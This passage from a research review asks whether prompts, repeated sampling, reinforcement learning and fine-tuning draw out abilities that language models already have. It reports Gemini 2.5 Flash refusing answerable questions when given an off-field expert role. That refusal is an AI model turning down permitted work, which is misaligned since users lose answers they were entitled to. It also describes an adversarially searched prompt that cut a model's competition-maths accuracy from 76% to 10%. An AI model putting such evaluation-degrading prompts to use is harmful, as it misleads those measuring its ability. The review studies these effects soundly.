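On MMLU-Pro, expert roles gave no significant gain in five of the six models. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved with all five expert roles. The engineering expert, for example, raised its accuracy by 8.9 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 14.8). This consistency makes the gain harder to dismiss than the young child role's success. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain, so a user could not have predicted which model would benefit.

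Some roles clearly hurt performance. All three low-knowledge roles lowered o4-mini's score on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler role also lowered GPT-4o's. When given the role of an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. A user who picks a role slightly outside the question's field may therefore get no answer from a model that could have given one.

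The Wharton control has a weakness, because every prompt, including the one without a role, began by telling the model that it was "a very intelligent assistant". If that sentence already had some of the effect of an expert role, the comparison would understate the effect of assigning a role. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Zheng and colleagues also found no gain over the question alone.

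*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) is much more favourable, claiming that accuracy rose by 12–44% across 20 models and seven tests. Its method combines the role with an instruction to reason step by step, so the figure isolates the role's effect only if the baseline used the same instruction without a role. The paper also cites an earlier trial in which a similar combination, with the role of a helpful mathematician, did not improve results and sometimes made them worse.

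### Gains on some tasks and losses on others

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) suggests that a single average can hide opposite effects. Hu and colleagues tested roles on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests in eight categories. Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored the MT-Bench answers out of 10.

On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with a very short role description and 66.3% with a long one. On MT-Bench, long expert descriptions raised scores for writing, roleplay, reasoning, extraction (pulling facts out of a text) and STEM. The largest gains were 0.65 points for extraction and 0.60 for STEM. Scores fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for mathematics.

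These figures appear to come from Qwen2.5-7B, and the pattern is less regular across models. The table gives the average results for three models with no role and with an expert role matched to each category.

| Model | MT-Bench, no role | MT-Bench, expert role | MMLU, no role | MMLU, expert role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 | 7.53 | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 | 7.16 | 59.8% | 58.4% |
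| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 | 7.46 | 68.4% | 46.3% |

Mistral-7B got worse in all eight MT-Bench categories, including writing. Even for Qwen2.5-7B, the detailed results show a gain of only 0.20 in extraction and a loss of 0.85 in humanities. Many of the category differences are also smaller than the stated uncertainty in the scores. The claim that roles help with open-ended work is therefore much weaker than "five of eight categories" suggests.

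Hu and colleagues suggest that a role puts the model into a mode of following instructions, at the expense of recalling facts. That may partly explain the drop in accuracy, but Llama-3.1-8B's results suggest a simpler problem. Its accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that had only become worse at recalling facts should still do at least as well as guessing. The role may have disrupted how the model gave its answer, for example by making it start an explanation where the test expected a letter.

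One of their examples does show a failure of reasoning. Asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3, Mistral-7B without a role correctly answered 35/36, since only a double one totals less than 3. In the role of a mathematics expert, it counted nine outcomes below 3, and its score fell from 9 to 1.5. In an example from the writing category, a role improved an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a report. The new version added a subject line and listed three aspects of the report to comment on, which are useful in any email.

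The study also included models trained on the long written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Roles helped these models with reasoning, coding and STEM whether or not the role was relevant. The average MT-Bench score of one such model, R1-Llama-8B, rose from 6.51 to 6.73 with matched experts and to 6.75 with the average of all twelve roles in the study. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the longer prompt, not to the expertise described in it. The irrelevant roles were a useful control, because comparing only the expert role with no role would have suggested that the expertise caused the gain.

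PRISM, a system from the same paper, is meant to keep the gains and avoid the losses. The model writes its own requests and answers each with and without an expert role. It compares the two answers twice, in both orders, and keeps the role-prompted answer only if it wins both times. Training on the kept answers produces a small add-on to the model, which a switch turns on or off for each new request. PRISM raised the MT-Bench averages of Qwen2.5-7B to 7.76, Mistral-7B to 8.99 and Llama-3.1-8B to 7.76, with almost no change on MMLU. Since the training text came entirely from the model itself, the gain looks like elicitation rather than teaching. But a model judge chose the training answers and another scored the results, so part of the gain may be a better fit to such judges' preferences.

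In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology under four conditions. One prompt assigned no role, and another assigned a general role such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". In the other two conditions, software selected a more detailed role from a set of 38, either by similarity to the question or by having a second model choose from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being shown which prompt had produced it.

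| Quality | No role | General role | Role chosen by similarity | Role chosen by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 3.99 | 4.01 |
| Expertise depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.92 |
| Relevance | 4.75 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.78 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.78 | 4.81 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.51 | 4.55 |
| Time-sensitive correctness | 3.95 | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.91 |
| Average | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.35 | 4.38 |

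The averages are almost identical, but every kind of role raised depth and lowered clarity. This is partly because the researchers wrote the detailed roles to encourage professional terminology. But the general roles had the same effects to a smaller degree, so the wording of the detailed roles doesn't fully explain the changes.

Whether the exchange was worthwhile depended on the question. When users wanted advice, for example about chest pain that gets worse on the stairs, roles chosen by a model raised the average score only slightly, from 4.38 to 4.40. When they wanted an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, the same method lowered it from 4.44 to 4.32. The larger loss makes sense because people who ask for an explanation usually don't share the expert's vocabulary.

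Both studies used small models or questions written for the experiment. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead started with real conversations in which users had assigned a role. They prepared two versions of each task, identical except for the role, and continued both for three to five turns with a simulated user. A model judge checked the answers against a list of specific requirements based on the version without the role.

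The results varied greatly among the eight models tested. The role raised scores for expert depth by 18 to 20 percentage points in the four Qwen3.5 models, 7.7 in GPT-5.4 and 1.0 in Llama-3.3-70B. It made almost no difference to the depth score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score for correct statements about the subject fell by 4.6 points but rose in the other seven models. Ji and colleagues report that the gains in depth remain after they control for length.

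The role's one consistently bad effect was that models became worse at following the instructions in each task that a program could check, such as a word limit or a list of forbidden words. Strict compliance fell by 17 to 30 points in every model. In one example, the user wanted a short hospital guideline on acute heart failure, without commas and with a title in a set format. The version by a "cardiologist" had more expert content, but it broke the formatting instructions and contained a reference that Ji and colleagues mark as fabricated. On average, though, the changes in unsupported detail were small, and GPT-5.4 became slightly more careful. The loss of compliance is the firmer finding because it comes from a rule-based check instead of a model's judgment.

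### Do the judges reward expertise or its tone?

Every trial above that found better open-ended answers relied on a language model to judge them. This is a serious problem because a role prompt changes how an answer sounds. If the judge mistakes a professional tone for quality, it will rate the answer higher even when the content is no better.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists documented biases of model judges, including a preference for longer answers and a preference for confident, authoritative answers, even wrong ones. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises work by Wu and Aji in which models preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones. *BiasScope* (2026) reports that judges can also rely too much on phrases such as "studies show" or "experts believe". According to *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), irrelevant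 or fabricated references might raise a score. The cardiologist's false reference could therefore have helped its answer if the judge didn't check it.

Layout also affects how models judge answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and lists. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73–97% of the time, whereas two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. This preference is directly relevant to role prompts because Hu and colleagues say that their STEM role adds no factual knowledge and steers the model towards a structure that better matches the judge's expectations.

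In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which includes writing a legal judgment. GPT-4.1 had reached up to 88.4% accuracy in controlled tests where it could consult retrieved documents. Its written judgments resembled real ones in format and tone and could seem professional to a non-expert, but the examiners found that they failed as legal writing. When another language model graded the work, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'. The study did not test role prompts, but mistaking professional style for quality would also make a role prompt look better than it is.

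This problem probably affects ExpertPrompting most, because GPT-4 gave an overall preference and the role-prompted answers were longer. Ji and colleagues used lists of requirements, which leave less room for tone to decide the result. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, the judge marked role-prompted answers down for clarity, so it was not simply rewarding everything that sounded professional. They acknowledge, however, that the judge may have favoured technical terms when scoring depth.

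To test this directly, an editor could rewrite the plain answers in an expert's tone without adding content. If judges then liked the rewritten answers as much as the role-prompted ones, tone would explain the gain. Blind comparisons by specialists would be better still, because specialists could also judge whether the added detail was correct.

### Why accuracy hardly changes

Multiple-choice tests score only the chosen letter, so they give no credit for the greater depth, better organisation and sensible warnings that an expert role might add. A role could therefore help a user who wants medical advice and have no effect on a medical exam. But the scoring doesn't explain why a role that is supposed to bring out expert knowledge doesn't lead to more correct answers.

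The most likely reason is that developers have already trained these models to answer correctly. In the mixture account, if post-training has shifted weight away from less skilled authors, an expert role has little left to add, while a toddler role can still make the model's answers worse. Basil and colleagues found roughly this asymmetry. The same asymmetry would appear if a post-trained model were simply following an instruction to act like a toddler, so the finding does not prove that the model infers a new author from the prompt.

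The instruction "Let's think step by step" may have become redundant in the same way. Earlier research found that it improved accuracy by an average of about 36%, but when Vaugrante and colleagues tried it in 2024, the average gain was zero. They note that the newest models seem to work in steps without being told to. That can't fully explain the result, because GPT-3.5 often didn't work in steps unprompted, and it showed no significant gain either.

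Nearly all of these trials used post-trained models, so the lack of a gain in accuracy is weak evidence against the default claim. A base model given "You are a physicist" might continue with a quiz or a piece of fiction as easily as with a physicist's work. The Professor Smith prompt from the TruthfulQA experiments doesn't isolate the effect of the role, because its truthful examples may have helped as much.

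An informative experiment would ask a base model and its post-trained version the same questions, with and without expert roles. If the default claim is true and a role is a good enough cue, the base model should gain more from the role. If neither model gained, the role might be a poor cue, and the next thing to try would be prompts that imitate documents experts write.

### One question under three prompts

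Xu and colleagues print GPT-3.5's answers to the request "Describe the structure of an atom", with and without a biography in the prompt. The table adds a third prompt, made up for comparison, that states what a physicist would look for in a good answer.

| Prompt | Wording | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Describe the structure of an atom." | The topic only |
| Role | A biography of a physicist who knows the particles, shells and forces in an atom, then the same request | A professional voice and some suggested content |
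| Criteria | The same request, then: "Say where the picture of orbiting electrons is misleading and what replaces it. Compare the size of the nucleus with that of the atom. Name the force that holds each part together." | Requirements that a reader can check |

Without a role, GPT-3.5 produced a fair summary of a school lesson on the atom. The answer described a nucleus of protons and neutrons surrounded by electrons in shells, gave the number of electrons the innermost and outermost shells can hold, and stated that the outermost electrons take part in chemical bonding.

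With the biography, the model added that atoms of one element can have different numbers of neutrons, and that electromagnetic and strong nuclear forces hold the atom together. It left out how many electrons each shell can hold. The answer has somewhat more physics, but the biography had already mentioned both forces, so the prompt gave the model a partial list of points to cover as well as a role.

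Both answers describe electrons as orbiting the nucleus. A physicist would probably add that this is only a rough picture, because electrons do not follow definite paths and quantum mechanics gives only the probability of finding one in a particular place. The criteria require that correction, but the plain request and the role do not. The criteria also require a comparison of sizes, which should show that the atom is tens of thousands of times wider than the nucleus. The user can therefore tell if the model omits either.

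Ji and colleagues argue that users who assign a role are specifying criteria, priorities and a level of reasoning. If so, writing the criteria down is safer, since the model may otherwise infer the wrong ones. For example, a physicist who teaches 14-year-olds and one who reviews research papers would want very different answers. Basil and colleagues likewise recommend that organisations work on task-specific instructions before they try expert roles.

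Criteria have a drawback as evidence for the retention claim. Whoever writes them must already know that the picture of orbiting electrons is misleading, so a better answer depends partly on the user's expertise as well as the model's. ExpertPrompting partly avoids this problem because GPT-3.5 wrote the biography and chose the forces as a topic without help. But the model therefore did some planning before it answered, which might have been useful without any mention of a physicist. A simple control would ask the model, with no mention of an expert, to list the points that a good answer should cover and then answer from the list. If those answers were as good as the ones with a biography, the planning would explain the improvement and the role would be unnecessary.

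## Prompts built from examples, automatic prompt search and repeated sampling

Besides a claim to expertise, a prompt can include finished examples of good work or detailed instructions that a program found by trial and error. A user can also sample many answers to the same prompt. None of these methods changes the model's parameters, but some of what is good in the output may come from the prompt or from whoever picks the best answer, rather than from the model.

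### Examples and imitated documents

Few-shot prompting puts a few examples before the task. To get a translation from a base model, a user might write three French sentences, each followed by its English version, and then a fourth French sentence alone. The most likely continuation is an English translation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, made the method well known. Its title suggests that the model learns the task from the examples.

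Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell questioned this in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), arguing that examples often help a model locate a task it has already learned. That must be largely true of translation, since nobody could learn French from three sentences. If so, other text could also help the model locate the task, and they proposed writing the beginning of a document that a good answer would naturally continue. One of their prompts was a short narrative in which a masterful translator flawlessly translates a French phrase.

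*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), by Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, introduced URIAL, a method that puts the same few example requests and good answers before every new request so that a base model responds like a chat assistant. With a prefix of three examples, which takes up 1,011 tokens, the base model Mistral-7B got an average score of 4.63 out of 5 from a language-model judge, compared with 4.44 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, its developer's own fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned version denied that Facebook had changed its name, which Lin and colleagues took as a sign that fine-tuning can make a model forget things.

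Three fixed examples cannot contain the answers to all the test questions, so the knowledge in URIAL's answers must have come from pretraining. This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis for ordinary chat. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the answers, because Lin and colleagues restyled the example answers and model judges are sensitive to style. Beating one company's early fine-tuned model also requires far less than expert-level performance.

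In a later paper, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Hao Zhao and colleagues evaluated URIAL on two standard tests of chat assistants. It generally performed worse than fine-tuning, especially with stronger base models. Adding carefully chosen examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Medprompt, which Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2023, combined examples with several other techniques. It raised GPT-4's score on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, from about 82% to about 90%. Solved examples chosen at random contributed roughly two percentage points. Adding reasoning written by GPT-4 to the examples contributed the most, between three and four points. Choosing examples similar to the question added about one point. The last two points came from asking the question several times,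 with the answer options in a different order each time, and taking the most common answer.

In a 2024 follow-up, *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored about 96% with a plain prompt, and adding examples lowered its score. OpenAI had already trained the model to write out its reasoning, so the largest part of Medprompt could add little. Prompting techniques that worked on older models may therefore be some evidence of what those models had learned, but they are poor advice for users of current models.

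### Searching for a prompt

A program may find a better prompt faster than a person can. In APE (2022), by Yongchao Zhou and colleagues, a language model reads some inputs with their correct outputs, proposes instructions that could connect them, and keeps the ones that score best. OPRO (2023), by Chengrun Yang and colleagues, also shows the model its earlier prompts and their scores before it proposes new ones. One instruction that OPRO found for school mathematics was to take a deep breath and work step by step. That instruction contains no mathematics, so any improvement came from eliciting ability the model already had.

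In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) give the model more information than a score. One of their tasks, HotpotQA, consists of questions that need facts from more than one document. The system searches once with the original question, summarises what it finds and then writes a second search query. The starting prompt for that second query lists only the inputs and the output. GEPA then repeats the following loop.

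1. It picks a prompt from those it has kept so far and runs the system on a small batch of training questions.
2. A scoring program grades each attempt and explains the grade in words, for example by listing failed requirements or a compiler's error message.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the attempts and the explanations, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt.
4. The system tries the same batch again. If the new prompt scores higher, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a separate set of questions.

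The final HotpotQA prompt fills most of a page. One of its rules is not to paraphrase the original question. Another is to query for the whole region when the question concerns that region but the first document gives only the population of a small parish.

The choice of prompt in the first step matters because a search that follows one promising prompt tends to get stuck. GEPA keeps every prompt that does best on at least one question, unless another kept prompt is at least as good on every question, and it favours prompts that lead on many questions when choosing which to revise. On four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best prompt overall.

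Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times, then changes the model's parameters to make the attempts that scored above average more likely. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each task.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts GEPA used |
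|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating tasks without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

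GEPA's gains were largest where the model had to follow an unfamiliar procedure, and a page of advice about the procedure helped. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, GEPA gained less than five points and reinforcement learning gained more than ten. Either Qwen3-8B needs more than the right instruction to solve hard mathematics problems, or GEPA did not find that instruction.

A prompt found by search can also give the model new information. The rule about regions came from failed attempts, so it was partly learned from the training questions. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9 points. This suggests that they contain useful facts about the tasks as well as wording that suits one model.

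One experiment explicitly supplied the model with outside knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write low-level code for a recent AMD chip, and when an attempt failed, the feedback could include passages about the error from technical manuals. GPT-4o alone used 4.3% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average, even after up to ten rounds of correction. With GEPA, it used 30.5%, and with a single prompt from the search, it used 26.9%. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, a prompt that supplies a capability cannot show that the model already had it, so some of this gain should be attributed to the manuals.

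Search can also make a model look much worse than it is. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal, it found an instruction that cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. The instruction added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, to an otherwise normal request. The model had not lost any mathematical ability, but it ended most of its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of its answer.

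### Many attempts at one problem

Repeated sampling adds nothing to the prompt. To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues drew $n$ samples for each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of groups of $k$ samples in which every sample is wrong. If $k$ is 2, 10 samples form 45 pairs. If 3 of the 10 samples are correct, both samples are wrong in 21 of those pairs, so pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%.

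With repeated sampling, Codex could write correct functions for many problems on which it usually failed. Chen and colleagues give three example problems on which a single sample from Codex is correct 90%, 17% and 0.5% of the time. In 100 independent attempts, Codex would almost certainly solve the first two and have a 39% chance of solving the third. Across all 164 HumanEval problems, the largest Codex solved 28.8% with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 72.3% according to the paper's detailed results, or 70.2% according to its abstract.

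Someone still has to pick out the correct function from the samples. Codex-S, a version of Codex fine-tuned on correct functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. When it generated 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the sample whose tokens had the highest average log-probability solved 44.5%, a gain of about 7 points out of a possible 40.

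Even a weak checker does much better. Programming contest problems usually include a few sample inputs with the correct outputs. For one set of introductory problems, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 programs per problem and kept only those that passed three such examples. A program picked from those was correct 22.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for a single unfiltered sample. Only 25.0% of the problems had any correct program among the 1,000, so three examples were enough to find a correct program for most of the problems that had one. Essays and short stories don't come with such examples. A thousand drafts would probably include some unusually good ones, but a skilled reader would have to find them.

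When a model samples many answers, one may also be correct by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. A random program is far less likely to pass a good set of hidden tests. A high pass@k is therefore better evidence of ability for code than for mathematics, unless someone also reads the reasoning.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

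Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to study how reinforcement learning changes a model. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions that other teams had trained by rewarding correct final answers to mathematics problems. The trained versions did better with one sample, but as $k$ rose to the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics test. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$.

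Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the first to 80% but lowers the second to zero. With one sample per problem, average accuracy rises from 5% to 40%. With 100 samples per problem, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues observed this narrowing in training. In one run, single-sample accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and that the base model sets an upper limit. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model stayed well above its base model at every $k$ in their comparison, as one would expect if it had learned something new.

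They also checked by hand whether correct answers were lucky guesses. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they examined 25 problems that the base model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with correct reasoning. The same was true for 5 of 6 of the harder AIME problems, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Their code and image experiments started from models that developers had already tuned, so only the mathematics results concern base models.

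For the retention claim, this is substantial evidence that base models can produce correct solutions that rarely appear in their samples. How much it shows about ability depends on $k$. A solution that appears once in a thousand samples is useless to someone who can't check the answers, and wouldn't meet Greenblatt and colleagues' requirement of high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs.

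Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k overstates the ability of base models. They counted a sample as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were right, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model at every $k$ tested, up to 1,024.

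They also explained why rewarding only the final answer should improve reasoning. Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts contain sound reasoning, that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and that faulty reasoning does so 30% of the time. The average reward is then 0.42. Attempts with sound reasoning average 0.48 above that, and the others average 0.12 below it. GRPO therefore makes sound reasoning more common even though nobody checks the reasoning.

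This argument explains how sound reasoning becomes more frequent, but not how a model could find reasoning it never produces. The experiment challenges Yue and colleagues more than the argument does, but it relies on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked the judge by hand, but it comes from a family of reasoning models and might be more lenient towards the long, explicit solutions that trained models write.

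Tasks that the starting model cannot do at all are a more direct test. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports on a family of puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model never fully solved, even with 128 attempts at each. After several stages of reinforcement learning, the model solved all of them. This is hard to explain as reinforcement learning just making an existing behavior more frequent. The result shows what reinforcement learning can add, but it doesn't measure the limits of a base model because the starting model had already been post-trained.

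Some gains of this kind don't come from the model's own exploration. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for several base models. The method finds problems that the model can barely solve or can't solve, gives it guidance from a teacher on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. The new ability may well come from the teacher.

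Much of the disagreement may come down to whether the model already has the parts of a solution. In early work, Chen and colleagues asked Codex to chain simple operations on text, such as converting to lower case. Codex could handle short chains, but each extra operation cut its success rate by a factor of two or three. Such a model has the component skills but lacks a reliable way to combine them.

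Reinforcement learning can sometimes enable a model to solve problems that its starting version can't solve even with repeated sampling. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models that had learned the component skills pulled ahead of their starting versions as the number of samples per problem grew, up to 512. A model that had only memorised complete solutions lost its lead within 32 samples. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they show that the model became more reliable, but not that it can solve chains it never could before.

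*OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could greatly raise accuracy on a single skill, such as rotating polygons, where it rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. But accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where the model needed a new kind of strategy.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring how often a model's samples contain complete solutions, and whether the model can do each step separately, before training it. If complete solutions already appear, reinforcement learning should mostly make them more frequent. If the model can do the steps but almost never completes a solution, it needs help combining them. If it cannot do the steps, it needs to learn them from other data first. In Qu's experiments on three small models, some that could do every step reliably still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution that training could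 reward. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps fixed this.

This framing is better than asking whether reinforcement learning in general elicits ability or teaches it. The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* found that about a third of the mathematics work it reviewed explicitly reported pass@k gains of the kind that suggests new ability. Yue and colleagues' upper limit therefore seems to describe many 2025 training runs fairly, but it seems too strong as a general rule.

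### Sharpening whole answers

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good solutions more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might achieve the same thing without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this. They sampled complete answers $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$p(x)^{\alpha}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the base model would write the whole answer and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. They call this the power distribution. It makes likely answers more likely, as a low temperature does, but a low temperature raises the probability of each token to a power separately and never considers what the token leads to.

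The difference can be large. In the earlier case, 60% of answers begin with token A and split evenly into ten versions, while 40% begin with token B and are identical. With $\alpha = 4$, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.25, low-temperature sampling sharpens the first-token probabilities of 60% and 40%, so about 84% of samples start with A. The power distribution sharpens the probabilities of whole answers, which are 40% for the B answer and 6% for each of the ten A answers, so more than 99% of samples are the B answer. This is an improvement if the A answers are ten different mistakes, but a serious error if they are ten wordings of the correct solution.

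Nobody can list every possible answer to calculate these probabilities, so Karan and Du approximate them by rewriting. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the probabilities of the two versions. In the simplest form, which rewrites at temperature 1, the program always accepts the new version if it is more probable. If the new version is half as probable as the old one, the program accepts it one time in eight when $\alpha = 4$. After ten attempts, the model adds the next block.

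The table shows the share of questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers correctly when it gives one answer to each. Its GRPO version had trained on mathematics problems.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power distribution | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

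This is cleaner evidence for the retention claim than a high pass@k, because power sampling uses no examples, training or checker. The improvement came entirely from the base model's own probabilities. Power sampling also preserved variety. When Karan and Du allowed many attempts at each MATH500 problem, it did better than GRPO and eventually matched the base model.

Most of the improvement, however, came from the low temperature, which accounts for 19 of the 25 points on MATH500. Sharpening whole answers added the other 6. The lead over GRPO on HumanEval is also less impressive because the GRPO model was trained for a different subject.

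Karan and Du estimate that their sampler generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling to achieve the extra accuracy. Later methods are more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, concentrate the rewriting on places where the model is uncertain about the next token, because rewriting the rest of the text would barely change it.

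All these methods assume that answers to which the base model gives a higher probability tend to be correct more often, an assumption that another paper titled *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) states plainly. The assumption would fail for a widely shared misconception, which also defeats a vote at low temperature. Length is another difficulty, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer. Chen and colleagues found that choosing the Codex sample with the highest total log-probability could be slightly worse than choosing at random. Karan and Du also got their best results at $\alpha = 4$, not at the highest values.

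The method has done less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. On MATH-500 it beat ordinary sampling by two to three points, but reinforcement learning gained about 13. On AIME problems, the method was no better overall than greedy sampling. The sampler worked less well on the longer solutions, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. Their ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6, so it already had some of the benefit that Karan and Du measured against a baseline at temperature 1.

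Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated answers with the base model, but wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, they inserted the trained model's token. This affected about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering nearly all of the gain from training.

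The first insertion was always "Alright", the trained model's habitual first word. Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no other help, raised accuracy to 13.2%. One word cannot teach the model mathematics, so this part of the gain is pure elicitation. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that traces the cue to Qwen3's training data, where it presumably introduces long worked solutions. In terms of the mixture formula, the word indicates what kind of document the model is writing.

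The later insertions added another 5.2 points, more than the earlier ones. Using the base model's own first choice at the same places recovered only 1.5 of those points, and inserting words such as "Wait" according to fixed rules did not work either. The base model could evidently carry out most of a solution once another model had made certain decisions for it. But that other model had been through reinforcement learning, so the result does not show that the base model could have made those decisions alone, and a small share of the tokens can require much of the skill.

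## Fine-tuning on small sets of skilled demonstrations

Fine-tuning on skilled people's work can improve a model's output much more than prompting can, but the improvement is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the skill from the demonstrations. A thousand examples can show a model what a good answer looks like, but they contain very little of what an expert knows. If so few are enough to produce the improvement, the model probably had most of the skill already.

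### How demonstrations change a model

Supervised fine-tuning starts from pairs of a request $x$ and a good response $y$. For each pair, the training program gives the model the request and has it predict the response one token at a time, always showing it the demonstrator's earlier tokens instead of its own. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $y_t$ for a token of the response and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, moves all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next few pairs. A full pass through the training set is called an epoch, and developers often run several. Unlike in pretraining, the requests usually don't count towards the loss, and somebody has chosen every response.

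In the mixture account, each demonstration is also evidence about which kind of author the model should imitate. In the earlier example, experts made up 10% of the authors, competent writers 60% and novices 30%. Suppose an expert is twice as likely as a competent writer to produce text like each demonstration, and four times as likely as a novice. If training followed Bayes' rule, the experts' share would rise from 10% to 84% after five demonstrations and to 99% after ten. The shift would stay in the parameters, so later users would not need examples in their prompts.

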